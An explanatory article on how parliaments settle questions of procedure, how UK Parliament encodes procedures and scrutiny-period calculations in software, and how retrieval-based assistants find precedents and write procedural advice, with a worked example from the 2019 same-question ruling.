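# Automated procedural advice and the expertise of parliamentary clerks

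## How legislatures decide questions of procedure

Automated procedural advice is guidance on a legislature's rules that software produces or helps to produce. These rules cover who may speak and for how long, when a bill may come to a vote, and which amendments members may propose. They can also determine the outcome of a vote. In 1851, the Legislative Council of the Australian colony of Victoria voted 14 to 13 for a motion to open its sittings with a prayer, but the motion failed because motions then needed a majority of at least two (Tonkin, 2024, *Prayer in parliamentary proceedings*).

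Members with a question about procedure ask a clerk, a politically impartial official who advises the legislature on its procedure. (In the US Congress this adviser is called the parliamentarian.) If a dispute arises during a sitting, the presiding officer (the Speaker, the President or whoever is in the chair) rules on it. Some parliaments now give part of the adviser's work to a procedural assistant, software that retrieves procedural sources or answers questions about them. An assistant that answers in prose relies on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. This training makes its answers fluent but not necessarily correct.

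A clerk's advice draws on documents and on tacit knowledge, which is know-how gained by experience that the clerk has not written down or cannot fully put into words. The share of this work that software could do depends first on what procedure consists of, and written rules make up less of procedure than an outsider would expect.

### The sources of procedure and their weight

The Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *Basis of Procedure* lists sources of procedure that would apply in most parliaments on the British model: constitutional and statutory provisions, standing orders, Speakers' rulings, and customary practices, which may change over time. The list for the US House of Representatives is longer. The Congressional Research Service (2008), the research arm of Congress, includes a manual by Thomas Jefferson, the rules of the party caucuses, and memorandums in which committees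 agree on who handles which subject.

The constitution and statutes come first, because a chamber cannot change them by its own vote. For example, the standing orders of the Victorian Legislative Council give its quorum as one third of the members, with a footnote to the Constitution Act 1975, which fixes the figure.

Standing orders, the written rules a chamber adopts for its own business, come next. The chamber can change them by a vote or layer other orders on top of them. The Parliament of Victoria's *Standing and sessional orders* describes three layers for the Council: permanent standing orders, sessional orders that vary them until the next election, and temporary orders that last until the House resolves otherwise. Even small differences between layers can matter. One sessional order replaced "will" with "may" in one standing order, which let the President skip reading out messages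 from the other house before the adjournment. The Legislative Council Procedure Committee's *Standing Orders review 2022* (2022) recommended no permanent change to that standing order, and the committee expected the sessional order to lapse. While the sessional order was in force, anyone who read only the standing order would have wrongly concluded that the President had to read the messages out. The Parliament now publishes an annotated version that merges the layers.

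A ruling is a presiding officer's decision on a disputed point of procedure. According to UK Parliament's *Speaker's rulings*, the Speaker may need to give one when new circumstances arise without a clear precedent. A precedent is a past ruling, decision or practice that guides a later case, and chambers differ in how strictly they follow precedent. The U.S. House of Representatives professes to follow *stare decisis*, the courts' principle of standing by earlier decisions. In the House of Commons of Canada, a Speaker's ruling serves as precedent unless the Speaker specifies otherwise, according to the House's page of rulings. But Canadian Speakers also examine every situation on its own merits, which leaves them room to depart from a predecessor's ruling, or at least to find that the facts are different.

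Legislatures also use manuals, the best known of which is Erskine May. Erskine May first published it in 1844, when he was a House of Commons library assistant, and later became Clerk of the House. UK Parliament's *Erskine May* (2019) presents the book as a description of how procedure has evolved and expressly not as a set of rules, so it is not binding in itself. But the Speaker regularly cites it in rulings, and notable rulings go into the next edition for later Speakers to consult. Most of the people who write it also give procedural advice. LexisNexis' *Erskine May Parliamentary Practice* (2026), the publisher's page for the 26th edition of October 2026, lists several serving clerks of both Houses as editors. With the new edition, copies of the 2019 text in libraries and databases are no longer the latest account.

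Unwritten practice is the hardest source to rank, because it formally gives way to a standing order but in daily use governs everything the standing orders leave open. Mark Hutton, one of Erskine May's editors, goes further. He argues, in a passage reproduced in The Week's *What is Erskine May?*, that Parliament has many rules but is not at root a rules-based organisation, because it operates by practice and precedent. The House of Commons of Canada's *Parliamentary Procedure* describes a similar balance in Canada, where the standing orders make up a comparatively small part of what a Speaker consults before ruling, and the House's own journals and debates are the richest and most reliable source of precedent.

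### From an objection to a ruling

A member who thinks there has been a procedural error raises a point of order. *Points of Order; Parliamentary Inquiries* (2016), from the US House compilation Deschler's Precedents, in effect defines this as an objection that the matter before the House violates a House rule or practice.

In February 2022, in her farewell speech to the Australian House of Representatives, Nicolle Flint said it was tempting to describe the Leader of the Opposition with a four-letter word that begins with L and ends with R, but that she would not because it would be unparliamentary. Nobody objected. CPA Australia Region's *Out of Order* (2024), an article by two officials of the House for the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association, treats the remark as one that the chair could have ruled out of order.

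Somebody must first retrieve the relevant rules, a step that provides only their text. Standing orders 88 to 90 forbid offensive words against a member and treat personal reflections on members as highly disorderly. The House's manual, *House of Representatives Practice*, adds that members may not avoid the ban by attributing the words to somebody else or by quoting them.

Interpretation is working out what the rules mean for this remark. Flint gave the first and last letters of the word and declined to say the rest, which could be seen as evading the rule, as quotation does, or as barely complying with it. The text does not settle the question, because the standing orders contain no general definition of "objectionable words", and the manual leaves the judgment to the chair, who is to consider the nature of the word and the context. Context mattered a lot that day. Flint went on to summarise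 the abuse she had received from men, including coarse words, and the two officials treat this as an instance in which the House did not follow its ban on attributing such words to someone else.

Procedural advice is an opinion on what the rules and precedents allow in a given case. Here the clerk would tell the Speaker which passages bear on the remark, how earlier Speakers treated similar ones, and which rulings would be defensible, since there may be more than one. Claressa Surtees, as Clerk of the House, told a committee that earlier rulings may guide a Speaker, and that without a fixed list of offensive words, the Speaker is free to consider unforeseen circumstances.

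The Speaker then decides and answers to the House for the result. The clerk's opinion is not binding. Usually the Speaker asks the member to withdraw the words, and the member does. A member who refuses may have to leave the chamber for an hour or may face a motion for suspension. Between August 2022 and June 2023 the officials counted 68 rulings on unparliamentary language in the House. One member refused to withdraw, and in two cases the Speaker agreed to reconsider after members appealed. Hansard, the official report of debates, had not captured 15 of the instances, so a search of the transcripts for precedents would miss them.

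The House can make the final decision on a question of procedure. In Australia, a member who disagrees with a ruling can immediately move dissent from it, and the members vote on the motion.

During a sitting, a clerk at the Table, in front of the chair, may retrieve a rule, interpret it and give advice in one whispered sentence. It helps to separate these steps before introducing any software. A program that returns standing order 90 has retrieved a rule, while one that writes "this remark is out of order" has interpreted the rule and given advice, even if its makers call it a search tool. The line between retrieval and interpretation is blurry, since choosing which passages are relevant already takes some view of the case. Advice is clearly distinct from a decision, which only the chair or the chamber has the authority to make, so neither program has decided anything.

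*Protecting parliamentary procedure*, a paper from the Australasian Study of Parliament Group, points out that a clerk's reading of a standing order may influence later decisions and become an informal part of practice even if nobody formally adopts it. Many questions also never reach the chair. Rogers, in *‘Servants of the House’*, recommends that members of the UK House of Commons show a petition to the Clerk of Public Petitions before anyone starts collecting signatures. If a member rewords the petition as advised, the Speaker has nothing to rule on, and the adviser's opinion in practice settles the question.

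### Westminster, Washington and Berlin

In the House of Commons, the clerks at the Table advise the chair, ministers, whips (the members who organise each party's votes) and members generally on any matter that may come up in a sitting, according to UK Parliament's *Clerk of the House*. This only works if all sides trust the adviser, and the terms of the job protect that trust. The Sovereign appoints the Clerk by Letters Patent, in the same way as a senior judge, which the UK Parliament regards as an important guarantee of independence. The Speaker makes the final ruling, and a member who wants to challenge it cannot appeal on the spot but has to put down a separate motion for debate.

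In the US Senate, the senators themselves have the final say on procedure. The parliamentarian advises the presiding officer, who is often just a senator taking a turn in the chair and who normally announces what the parliamentarian has advised. Any senator may then appeal, and the Senate settles the question by vote, usually with a simple majority. A majority that dislikes a correct reading of the rules can therefore replace it, and chambers have occasionally done so. The House of Representatives has its own parliamentarian, whose office tries to apply the relevant precedent to each question for consistency.

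Under the 2010 rules of procedure archived by Germany's Bundestag, the President settles doubts about the rules that arise during a sitting, but each ruling applies only to that case. For an interpretation to apply more broadly, the Bundestag must adopt it after its rules committee has examined the question. The President's rulings therefore carry less weight as precedents than those of a Speaker in London or Ottawa. Officials of the Bundestag's administration advise the President.

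The German Bundestag also relies on practice, even when it first meets after an election and has not yet adopted any rules of procedure. On 25 March 2025 Gregor Gysi, who was presiding until members elected a President, announced that by standing practice the sitting would begin under the previous Bundestag's rules. He was presiding under those same rules, which gave the chair to the longest-serving member willing to take it. The AfD, a right-wing opposition party, objected to the practice. The transcript, Bundestag's *1. Sitzung* (2025), records its co-leader Alice Weidel calling out that it was no practice at all. Standing orders could not settle the dispute, because it was about which standing orders applied.

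### How practice became a rule in Victoria

In the Legislative Council of Victoria, the practice of making an Acknowledgement of Country became a written rule. The acknowledgement is a short statement that recognises the Aboriginal traditional owners of the land. In early 2016 the Council's President began to make one after reading the Lord's Prayer, although standing order 4.02 required only the prayer. At first this happened weekly. In *Daily Prayer*, a speech to the Council that March, Pennicuik (2016) describes it as a recent change in both houses "at the beginning of each week".

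On the text alone, a President who left out the Acknowledgement would have broken no standing order. A later exchange, which the former member Fiona Patten has put on her website, gives an idea of how the chair saw such practices. Patten had said that the President asked members to stand for the Acknowledgement. He corrected her, explaining that he chose to stand, as he did for messages from the Governor, and that the standing orders did not necessarily prescribe any of this. Members could join him if they liked.

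In the same exchange, Patten asked the Leader of the Government whether he would change the daily schedule. Another member raised a point of order, seeking a ruling on whether this set a precedent for asking the Leader about parliamentary process. The President asked for time to come back to it. Eighteen minutes later Patten put a new version that concerned the Leader's ministerial job, asking him to make representations as Minister for Aboriginal Affairs. The transcript that Patten reproduces in *Acknowledgement of Country* contains no ruling and no record of advice, so it is unclear whether a clerk suggested the new wording.

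The Acknowledgement began as a precedent, then entered the Council's temporary orders and finally the standing orders. *Protecting parliamentary procedure* gets this broadly right but omits the middle stage. The Acknowledgement was in the temporary orders by September 2022, as the Leader of the Government, Jaclyn Symes, told the chamber in the debate recorded in Parliament of Victoria's *Standing orders* (2022). On 20 September she moved to write it into four standing orders, including 4.02, from the start of the next Parliament, so that it would be part of the first day's proceedings. The opposition did not resist, having checked that the Lord's Prayer stayed where it was. The Acknowledgement went from habit to permanent rule in under seven years. The prayer took longer, as Presidents read it from 1857 but it did not enter the standing orders until 1883.

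That day the Council was also adopting a general revision of its standing orders, much of it prompted by the clerks. Symes said she thought members would know many of the "new" rules so well that they might not realise the standing orders had never contained them. The Procedure Committee also dropped several rules from the standing orders, including a time limit on new members' first speeches, which nobody applied, and two restrictions on questions, which nobody enforced any more. It removed a ban on raising, in the adjournment debate, a matter that members had discussed in the previous six months, because it considered the ban unclear and hard to apply.

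## Encoding procedural rules so that software can apply them

Some procedural rules are precise enough for a computer to apply. If members have 40 days to object to something, and the law defines which days count, a program can calculate the deadline from the starting date and a calendar. Programs like this use a rule model, a formal representation of a procedure that lets software compute which steps are open. People read the rules and write the model by hand. The software does not generate its own account of the rules, so it will not make one up, but it will apply the model the same way every time, even where its writers misread a rule.

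A team of librarians and developers at the UK Parliament has modelled procedure in this way and publishes its models, code and informal weekly notes. According to UK Parliament's weeknotes for 2021, the team had finished remapping the procedures for statutory instruments, laws that ministers make under powers given by an Act, by that spring. It called its map for treaties a "hot mess" and was about to start work on it.

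### Steps, routes and work packages

The team thinks of a procedure as a map, with steps as the places and routes as the directions between them, according to UK Parliament's overview of the models. A step describes something that could happen, such as a minister laying a paper before the House of Commons (formally presenting it). When a minister does lay a paper, the record of that event "actualises" the step, in the terms of UK Parliament's *Procedure ontology*, the formal description of the data.

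A work package gathers the events that concern one instrument, bill or treaty. All instruments under the same procedure share one map, and each has a work package that records how far it has got. Some steps, such as the minister's signature, take place outside Parliament. A clock can link two steps that are a number of days apart. A step or route can also carry a citation to the Act, standing order or Speaker's ruling behind it, so a clerk can check the source.

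The model must include details that nobody would need to explain to a clerk. For example, the database stores the date of an event but not the time, so if an instrument completed two steps on one day, the website might show "Procedure concluded" before "Instrument approved". The team had to number the steps to put them in a sensible order.

### How the software works out what may happen next

Small logical operations connect the events on a map. An AND step needs both its inputs to be true, an OR step needs only one, and a NOT step reverses its input. Arithmetic steps count how often something has happened and compare the totals. The software starts from the events that have happened and follows the routes through these operations, giving each route a value.

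The software also has to distinguish what must happen from what may happen. UK Parliament's *Parsing procedure maps with step types* does this with a "decision step". If the value TRUE reaches an event directly, the procedure requires the event. If TRUE passes through a decision step, it becomes ALLOWS, and the event is optional. With any other value, the event is neither required nor allowed.

For example, laying an instrument before both Houses causes the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments to consider it. The Government may table a motion to approve the instrument once the committee has considered it, or once a dispensation removes the need to wait. These two alternatives feed an OR step. Its output goes through a decision step to the motion, because the Government does not have to table it.

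A minister may also withdraw an instrument before the committee gets to it. The committee then no longer has to report, but it still may, so "causes" should become "allows". This rule takes one sentence to state, and a clerk would probably apply it without noticing, but the original design could not express it because AND and OR steps did not accept ALLOWS as an input. UK Parliament's weeknotes describe how the team extended both kinds of step and rewrote the parsing code.

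The maps are hard for people to read because the team designed them mainly for machines. A member who has moved a motion often asks to withdraw it after a debate, but the map has no route from the debate to the withdrawal. UK Parliament's *Design notes for procedure maps* explains that withdrawal becomes possible when the chair proposes the question and remains possible throughout the debate, so a second route would be redundant. Someone reading the map as a flowchart could easily conclude that withdrawal was impossible.

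The maps are also large. The map for "made affirmative" instruments, which lapse unless Parliament approves them within a set period, had 1,231 routes in 2021. Two members of the team spent several hours checking the data and found one wrong route. This is a low error rate, but they were checking data entry and could not establish whether the map described the procedure correctly.

### A worked example: 40 days to annul an instrument

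Most readers will find the date calculators easier to follow than the maps. The House of Commons Library's *Parliamentary time*, a website formerly called the Egg Timer, has one that finds when a scrutiny period ends and another that works backwards from a target date to find the latest possible start. Both calculators cover dates after June 2017.

Under the "made negative" procedure, an instrument becomes law without a vote, but either House has 40 days to pass a motion, called a prayer, to annul it. Prayers are uncommon. Parliament's data listed 82 in the Commons between July 2017 and July 2025, while UK Parliament's *Objection period ends* had more than 4,300 entries for objection periods. The Hansard Society's *Living on a prayer motion* explains that a member who objects after the deadline has to ask for the instrument to be revoked instead of annulled.

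Calculating the 40-day period requires the date of laying and a calendar for both Houses. Under section 5 of the *Statutory Instruments Act 1946*, the period begins with the day of laying. Section 7 excludes any time when Parliament is dissolved for an election or prorogued between sessions, or when both Houses are adjourned for more than four days. An ordinary weekend therefore counts, as does a day when only one House is on a long recess.

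UK Parliament's *Scrutiny end date for bicameral instruments with either House sitting* sets out the calculation as a short loop. The program sets a counter to zero and goes through the calendar one day at a time, starting with the day the instrument is laid. It adds one for each day that is a scrutiny day in either House, and returns the date on which the counter reaches 40.

In one case from 2026, a minister signed an instrument on 9 July and laid it before both Houses on 13 July. According to UK Parliament's *Recess dates and non-sitting periods*, the Commons was in recess from 17 July to 31 August and from 16 September to 11 October. The Lords left later, on 24 July and 18 September, and came back on the same days as the Commons.

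| Dates in 2026 | Status of the Houses | Days counted | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–23 July | Lords not yet in recess | 11 | 11 |
| 24 July–31 August | Both in recess | 0 | 11 |
| 1–17 September | Lords not yet in recess | 17 | 28 |
| 18 September–11 October | Both in recess | 0 | 28 |
| 12–23 October | Neither in recess | 12 | 40 |

The last day is 23 October, which matches UK Parliament's timeline for the instrument. Without recesses it would have been 21 August, so the adjournments added nine weeks. The instrument came into force on 6 August. If a House had annulled it in October, anything already done under it would have remained valid.

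The date of laying can greatly affect when the objection period ends. UK Parliament gives 3 September as the last day for an instrument laid on 17 June, because 37 of its 40 days had passed before the summer recess. That instrument was laid only 26 days before the one in the table, but its objection period ended 50 days earlier. If a minister lays an instrument during a recess, the count starts when the recess ends. For an instrument laid on 26 May 2026, UK Parliament gives the last day as 10 July, the 40th day counting from 1 June.

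All these dates depend on the calendar, and Parliament warns that the pattern of recesses can change. If the loop reaches a period with no announced sitting days, it stops and shows an error message, which is better than guessing. The calendar can have gaps even for dates that are close. On 24 December 2025, the calendar of the House of Commons Library (2025) listed the Lords as in Christmas recess but described the day in the Commons as "of unknown type".

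### Choosing the right count

Not all forty-day periods are counted the same way. UK Parliament's *Calculation styles* lists six ways of counting. For some instruments the count pauses only if both Houses rise, and for others it pauses if either does. A "proposed negative" instrument is a draft that committees examine to decide whether it needs a fuller procedure. Its ten-day period begins on the first day after laying when both Houses sit. UK Parliament's *Scrutiny end date for proposed negative statutory instruments* counts each House's sitting days separately until both have reached ten.

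Someone has to choose the right style before the program can count the days. UK Parliament's *Scrutiny end date*, the guide to the calculator, tells users to check the enabling Act for some instruments and, for a treaty, to check whether the Government has extended the period. For legislative reform orders, which ministers can use to amend Acts, the days between a committee's recommendation and the House's rejection of it do not count, and the guide advises users to contact the committee's staff if in doubt.

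Encoding can also involve choosing between two readings of the law. Tax instruments go only to the Commons, and UK Parliament's *Scrutiny end date for Commons only statutory instruments* counts only Commons days for them. But according to Erskine May's *Time limits*, Lords sitting days also affect the period for these instruments, unless the parent Act provides otherwise. The wording of the 1946 Act seems to support Erskine May, because section 7 replaces references to Parliament and to either House with references to the Commons only in sections 4 to 6, and the rule about long adjournments is in section 7 itself. The calculator may follow the practice of the House, though the comments in its code cite only the Act.

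With the 2026 recesses, the last day for an instrument laid before the Commons alone on 13 July would be 23 October on Erskine May's reading and 1 November by the calculator's method, a difference of nine days. A member who relied on the later date could table a prayer too late, and the date alone would not show that there was any doubt.

The code states its rule exactly, but some of the prose around it does not. UK Parliament's *Motion (prayer) to stop the instrument being law tabled* gives the limit as "40 sitting days", which would exclude weekends and make the deadline much later. Neither the Act nor the calculator counts this way. A program that answers questions from published text could repeat the mistake.

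### Which version of a standing order applied

A calculator for 2026 can use today's rules, but someone studying an old ruling needs the rules as they stood at the time. The UK Parliament therefore publishes versioned standing orders for the Commons. It divides the text into fragments, gives each fragment a permanent number, and records the wording and dates of each version.

Numbering alone can cause confusion. UK Parliament's list of versions shows that one fragment referred to Standing Order No. 95A, on statutory instruments, in 1960 and to No. 100 by August 1963. A reader who finds "No. 95A" in a debate from 1961 needs to look it up in the standing orders of that year. Another fragment, about giving advice to the Speaker, was paragraph (c) when it first appeared in January 2004 and is paragraph (d) in the October 2022 version, which UK Parliament lists as current. The wording is the same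 in both, but an old reference to paragraph (c) would now lead to a different provision.

The text in force is not always enough, because a House can suspend a standing order without deleting it. The Commons suspended, and later rescinded, English Votes for English Laws, a set of rules that gave members from English constituencies an extra say on some legislation. During the suspension, a program that read only the standing orders would have found rules that had no effect, much like the reader in Victoria who missed the sessional order. In the procedure model, every route, clock and procedure can have an "availability", either open or closed for a given period, and a closed one can reopen. The software can then give the right answer if somebody records the change in time.

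### Where encoding fails

Some words cannot be reduced in advance to a count or a yes-or-no test. Lawyers call these words open-textured. They have clear cases, but whoever wrote the rule left the rest to later judgment. The 1946 Act has an example near its 40-day rule. A minister must normally lay an instrument before it comes into force, but can lay it afterwards "if it is essential" for the instrument to take effect sooner. Software can compare the two dates and flag an instrument that came into force before it was laid. It cannot calculate whether this was essential, so a model that included the exception would need a person to decide.

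The same goes for the convention that ministers lay negative instruments at least 21 days before they take effect, "wherever possible". The instrument in the worked example had 24 days. If an instrument had only 15 days, a program could report the shortfall, but the scrutiny committees would want to hear the minister's reasons.

Other rules leave the judgment expressly to the chair. In a version from the reign of Elizabeth II, published by UK Parliament, the Commons standing order on motions to annul instruments barred members from resuming an adjourned debate after eleven o'clock. Software can apply that rule by checking the time. But the order also required the Speaker to interrupt business and adjourn the debate if the Speaker judged that the time for it had not been adequate. A programmer could encode the consequence and have the software wait for the Speaker's decision. Replacing "adequate"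 with a fixed number of minutes would make the rule computable, but it would remove a discretion that the House had given the Speaker.

Even a rule about counting days can need a ruling from the Speaker before software can apply it. After George VI died in 1952, the Commons set aside days for swearing in members, and it was unclear whether these counted towards the period for objecting to an instrument. The Speaker ruled that they did, so a programmer can now include such days in the count.

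Members can also do something new without changing any rule, by combining accepted parts of procedure in a way nobody has described before. According to the design notes, the maps will therefore never be finished. For example, the team had to extend its treaty map when ministers began making statements to Parliament on agreements in principle and the progress of negotiations. UK Parliament's weeknotes for 2023 record that the map and the data were easy to change but the website's code was not.

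Sometimes a House does not follow its own procedure. Only members of the Commons should consider an instrument that goes to the Commons alone, but the Joint Committee might consider it because nobody tells the members from the Lords to leave. The team does not change the map to fit such a mistake, so the diagram may look broken because the record of events no longer matches the permitted routes. This seems right, since a map changed to fit every error would soon permit almost anything. But somebody has to tell a mistake from a new practice, and the two can look alike at first in a chamber that works by precedent.

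The modellers also could not work out some steps themselves, so part of their work was finding the right person to ask. In June 2023, they asked a colleague about one such step. She could usually answer these questions, but she did not know this one. They then met another official, Mr Korris, who explained that the step applied to a very small group of instruments and that Parliament received no message when it happened. UK Parliament (2023) notes that this saved the team some work.

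The team did not expect better technology to solve these problems. *Teaching parliamentary procedure to machines*, its 2020 talk at the SEMANTiCS conference, attributes many of the constraints on the work to a democratic system that is "necessarily flexible, adaptive and evolutionary", and its abstract emphasises non-technical approaches. That view reflects the technology of the time, when "teaching" a machine procedure meant months of modelling by hand. Language models can now read a standing order that nobody has encoded and answer questions about it, which removes much of that labour. They can at least discuss an open-textured word where a rule model has to stop, but they do not supply a practice that nobody has written down.

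## How a procedural assistant finds precedents and writes an answer

A language model that relies on its training alone may mix up the rules of several parliaments or cite a ruling that no Speaker gave. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduces this risk. The software first searches a set of documents, called its corpus, for relevant passages, and the model then writes an answer from what the search found. Errors in the search can therefore lead to a wrong answer.

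One question, which mattered a lot in March 2019, can illustrate the steps. Once the House of Commons has decided a motion, may the Government put it to the House again in the same session?

### The same-question ruling of March 2019

The Government needed the Commons to approve its agreement for leaving the European Union, but the House rejected it by 230 votes on 15 January 2019 and by 149 on 12 March. There were strong rumours of a third attempt, so on 18 March the Speaker, John Bercow, told members what would be in order. Hansard (2019) records his statement and the questions that followed.

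Bercow started from page 397 of Erskine May's 24th edition, which said that a motion "the same, in substance" as one the House had decided could not be brought again in that session. According to the same page, the chair was to judge whether two motions were substantially the same. Bercow dated the convention to 2 April 1604, mentioned rulings from 1864 to 1912, and noted that Erskine May referred to twelve rulings up to 1920.

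He did not rule out a third vote. The Government could bring a new proposition, but not one that was the same or substantially the same as the one the House had just rejected. He considered the second vote proper because the Government had by then agreed legal changes with the EU and published three new documents alongside its motion.

Some of Bercow's answers to members added to the ruling. Jacob Rees-Mogg asked whether the motion could return in a new session, and Bercow agreed that it could. He told Hilary Benn, as a first reaction, that a third motion would probably need a demonstrable change to the proposition, and that a change of opinion about it would not count.

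Two later rulings applied the test. On 28 March Bercow accepted a motion because it covered only the withdrawal agreement, whereas the previous one had also covered the political declaration, as Parallel Parliament's *Speaker's Statement* (2019) records. In October he refused a motion that was in substance the same as the one the House had decided two days earlier. Parallel Parliament's *Speaker's Statement Debate* (2019) shows that he considered the circumstances as well as the substance. According to UK Parliament's *Statement from the Speaker of House of Commons*, a change in either can be enough to let a motion return.

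A good answer would therefore begin "no, if the motion is the same in substance". It would add that the chair judges whether it is the same, that a real change can make the motion a new question, and that a new session removes the bar. No single passage contains all of these points, so the assistant has to combine several.

### Choosing the corpus

Someone first has to decide which documents the assistant may search. UK Parliament publishes its modelling team's list of 18 possible sources, which range from legislation and standing orders to guides for government departments. The list also shows that these sources can be awkward to use.

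Seventeen of the 18 are available as web pages, but only three (legislation, Speakers' rulings and Hansard) are available as XML, a format that labels the parts of a document so that software can distinguish a speaker's name from a heading. For the rest, a program has to work out from the layout where one rule ends and the next begins. The latest version of the MPs' guide to procedure exists only as a PDF, so a program that collected web pages would pick up an older version. The list's own labels also need checking, because both sets of House of Lords standing orders are entered under "Commons". If an assistant copied that label, a search limited to the Lords would leave them out.

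A parliament may also need permission to include Erskine May, the book its Speaker is most likely to cite. Open licences cover 17 of the sources, but LexisNexis and the trustees of the May Memorial Fund own the copyright in Erskine May.

A corpus can also start too late. Parlex, a search tool for British civil servants, holds Hansard only from 2020, according to *Parlex*, the official description by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It therefore lacks Bercow's 2019 rulings on repeated motions. A search for those rulings would still return the closest passages available, even if none were relevant, and a model could write a fluent answer from them.

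Scanned documents can leave unnoticed gaps in a procedural assistant's sources. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, found no open interface for fetching Greek parliamentary transcripts or laws, so they had to extract the laws from PDFs. For their bulk archive, their program discarded scanned pages that yielded too little text. This is reasonable when cleaning data for statistics, but a procedural assistant built the same way might be missing the page that contains an exception to a rule.

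Old manuals cause the opposite problem, because the text is there but no longer reliable. NSW Parliament's *Legislative Assembly Practice Procedure and Privilege* carries a notice that the current edition is under review and refers readers to the standing orders and another guide for current practice. A program that collected only the chapters would lose this warning. A current text may also depend on an old one. Erskine May's *The rule against anticipation* covers the rule that limits debate on matters the House is due to discuss later, and it refers readers to the 1989 edition for the rule's earlier application.

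### Splitting documents into passages

The software then cuts the documents into passages, which developers call chunks. A whole day's debate covers too many subjects to compare usefully as one unit, and a single sentence may make no sense alone. Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari (2026), in *Who Speaks Matters*, cut 40,416 speeches from the Italian Chamber of Deputies into 151,073 passages for ParliamentRAG, a system that summarises the parties' positions on a policy. The system records each passage's exact place in the transcript.

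Pellet, Perez and Puren (2026), in *ORDER*, tried fourteen ways of cutting the 1887 debates of the French Chamber of Deputies into passages, including by a fixed number of characters, by speaker's turn, by groups of three turns, and at votes or amendments. For legal texts, *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) used passages of a fixed size because the articles of a law vary so much in length. Standing orders vary in length too, but passages of a fixed size may separate a rule from the proviso that follows it.

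A ruling can lose its meaning if the software makes each speaker's turn a separate passage. In his answer to Rees-Mogg, Bercow mentioned "a new Session" and called the point "self-evidently valid", but only the question stated what the point was. Without the answer, the question is just something a member asked. Groups of three turns would keep the two together.

### Comparing vectors

An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In ParliamentRAG each list has 1,536 numbers. Passages with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions, even if they have few words in common. The software also turns the question into a vector and looks for the passages whose vectors are closest. This method, called semantic search, can match "put to the House again" with Bercow's "resubmit", which a keyword search would miss. Keyword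 search is still better for exact strings such as "Standing Order No. 95A", so using both makes sense.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector p, it is

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The top line multiplies each number in q by the matching number in p and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, with the simple two-number vectors q = (3, 4) and p = (4, 3), the top line is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom line is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96. A score of 1 means that the vectors point in exactly the same direction.

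This formula doesn't account for a passage's date or authority. That matters in a parliament, where members and Speakers have repeated the same phrases for centuries. In Hansard (1912), a member argues that "the same Question shall not be offered twice in the same Session". In Hansard (1942), the Speaker quotes almost the same words from Erskine May, but to explain a different rule, which forbids reviving a debate that has ended. A standing order that UK Parliament gives in its 1882 wording stops a member who has moved to adjourn a debate from moving "any similar Motion" during that debate. All three passages closely resemble the question about repeated motions.

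The table shows how a search might rank seven passages. The scores are invented for illustration and do not come from any real system.

| Rank | Passage | Invented score | What it is | Needed for the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Member's argument, 1912 | 0.91 | An objection, not a ruling | No |
| 2 | Erskine May, 24th edition, page 397 | 0.89 | The rule as the Speaker cited it in 2019 | Yes |
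| 3 | Speaker's explanation, 1942 | 0.86 | A ruling on a different rule | No |
| 4 | Standing order on adjournment motions, 1882 | 0.82 | Old wording of a different rule | No |
| 5 | Bercow's test, 18 March 2019 | 0.79 | A ruling on the point | Yes |
| 6 | Bercow's decision, 28 March 2019 | 0.71 | The test applied to a changed motion | Yes |
| 7 | Exchange about a new session, 18 March 2019 | 0.58 | An exception | Yes |

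Precision at k and recall at k measure how well such a search has done. Precision at k is the share of the first k results that are relevant, and recall at k is the share of all the relevant passages that appear among those results. Suppose the software passes the first five results to the model. Two of them are relevant, so precision at 5 is 0.4. The table contains four relevant passages, so recall at 5 is 0.5. The model would get the rule and the test but not the exception for a new session. Passing it seven results would fix this example, but in a real corpus thousands of other passages could take the extra places.

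### Reranking the results

Many systems therefore sort the first results again by other criteria. ParliamentRAG adds up five scores with fixed weights: 0.35 for relevance to the question, 0.25 for salience, 0.20 for coverage of the parliamentary groups, 0.15 for diversity and 0.05 for the speaker's authority. These weights suit a tool that summarises political positions but would not suit a procedural assistant. The authority score estimates a deputy's expertise in the subject from things like profession and committee work. It does not measure the power to give a ruling. The salience score favours political content over procedural language, and the developers also removed procedural passages, such as announcements of votes, when they prepared the transcripts.

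A procedural assistant could filter out rules that were not in force on the relevant date and give a ruling more weight than a member's argument. But there is no simple formula for ranking passages. Putting the newest first would be right for two versions of a standing order but often wrong for precedents, since in 2019 Speaker Bercow relied on rulings more than a century old.

A large collection can also crowd a small one out of the search results. Pellet and his co-authors searched the 1887 debates together with two newspapers. The debates were more than thirty times the size of both papers combined, and they supplied 80.6% of the top three results even for questions that only the newspapers could answer. Hansard could easily crowd out the standing orders, which are tiny by comparison. To counter this, the French project predicted which collections each question needed and gave each of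 those an equal share of the results.

### Writing the answer and attaching citations

The software now sends the language model the question, the chosen passages, and instructions, such as to use only these passages and to cite them. These instructions make the model less likely to invent content but do not prevent it from doing so.

ParliamentRAG has a stronger safeguard for quotations. The model inserts a placeholder with the position of the passage, and an ordinary program copies the words from the transcript, so the model never writes a quotation itself. Every quotation in the test matched its source. NotebookLM, a Google product that the developers tested for comparison, relied only on instructions in its prompt, and about 5% of its quotations did not match word for word. A procedural assistant should copy the text of rules and rulings in the same way as ParliamentRAG. But copying guarantees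 only that the quoted words are accurate, because the model still writes the sentences around them.

The instructions can also cover what the model should do if the passages contain no answer. *Derivation Prompting* (2026) gives the model a list of permitted steps for getting from the documents to an answer, including a "NoInfo" rule. In its toy example, the documents are about deforestation and biodiversity, the question is about bees, and the model replies that it does not have the information. Questions about parliamentary procedure are harder, because a search will nearly always find something that looks relevant.

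### Errors particular to procedure

Suppose an assistant answers: "Yes. In March 2019 the Speaker allowed the Government to bring back its Brexit deal after the House had rejected it." This is true of the second vote, and the link to Hansard would work. But the second vote was in order because the deal had changed, so it does not show that the Government may bring back an unchanged motion. Someone who compared the sentence with its source would find nothing wrong with it, because the error is in the step from the source to "yes". (A later section deals with how often human reviewers catch such errors.)

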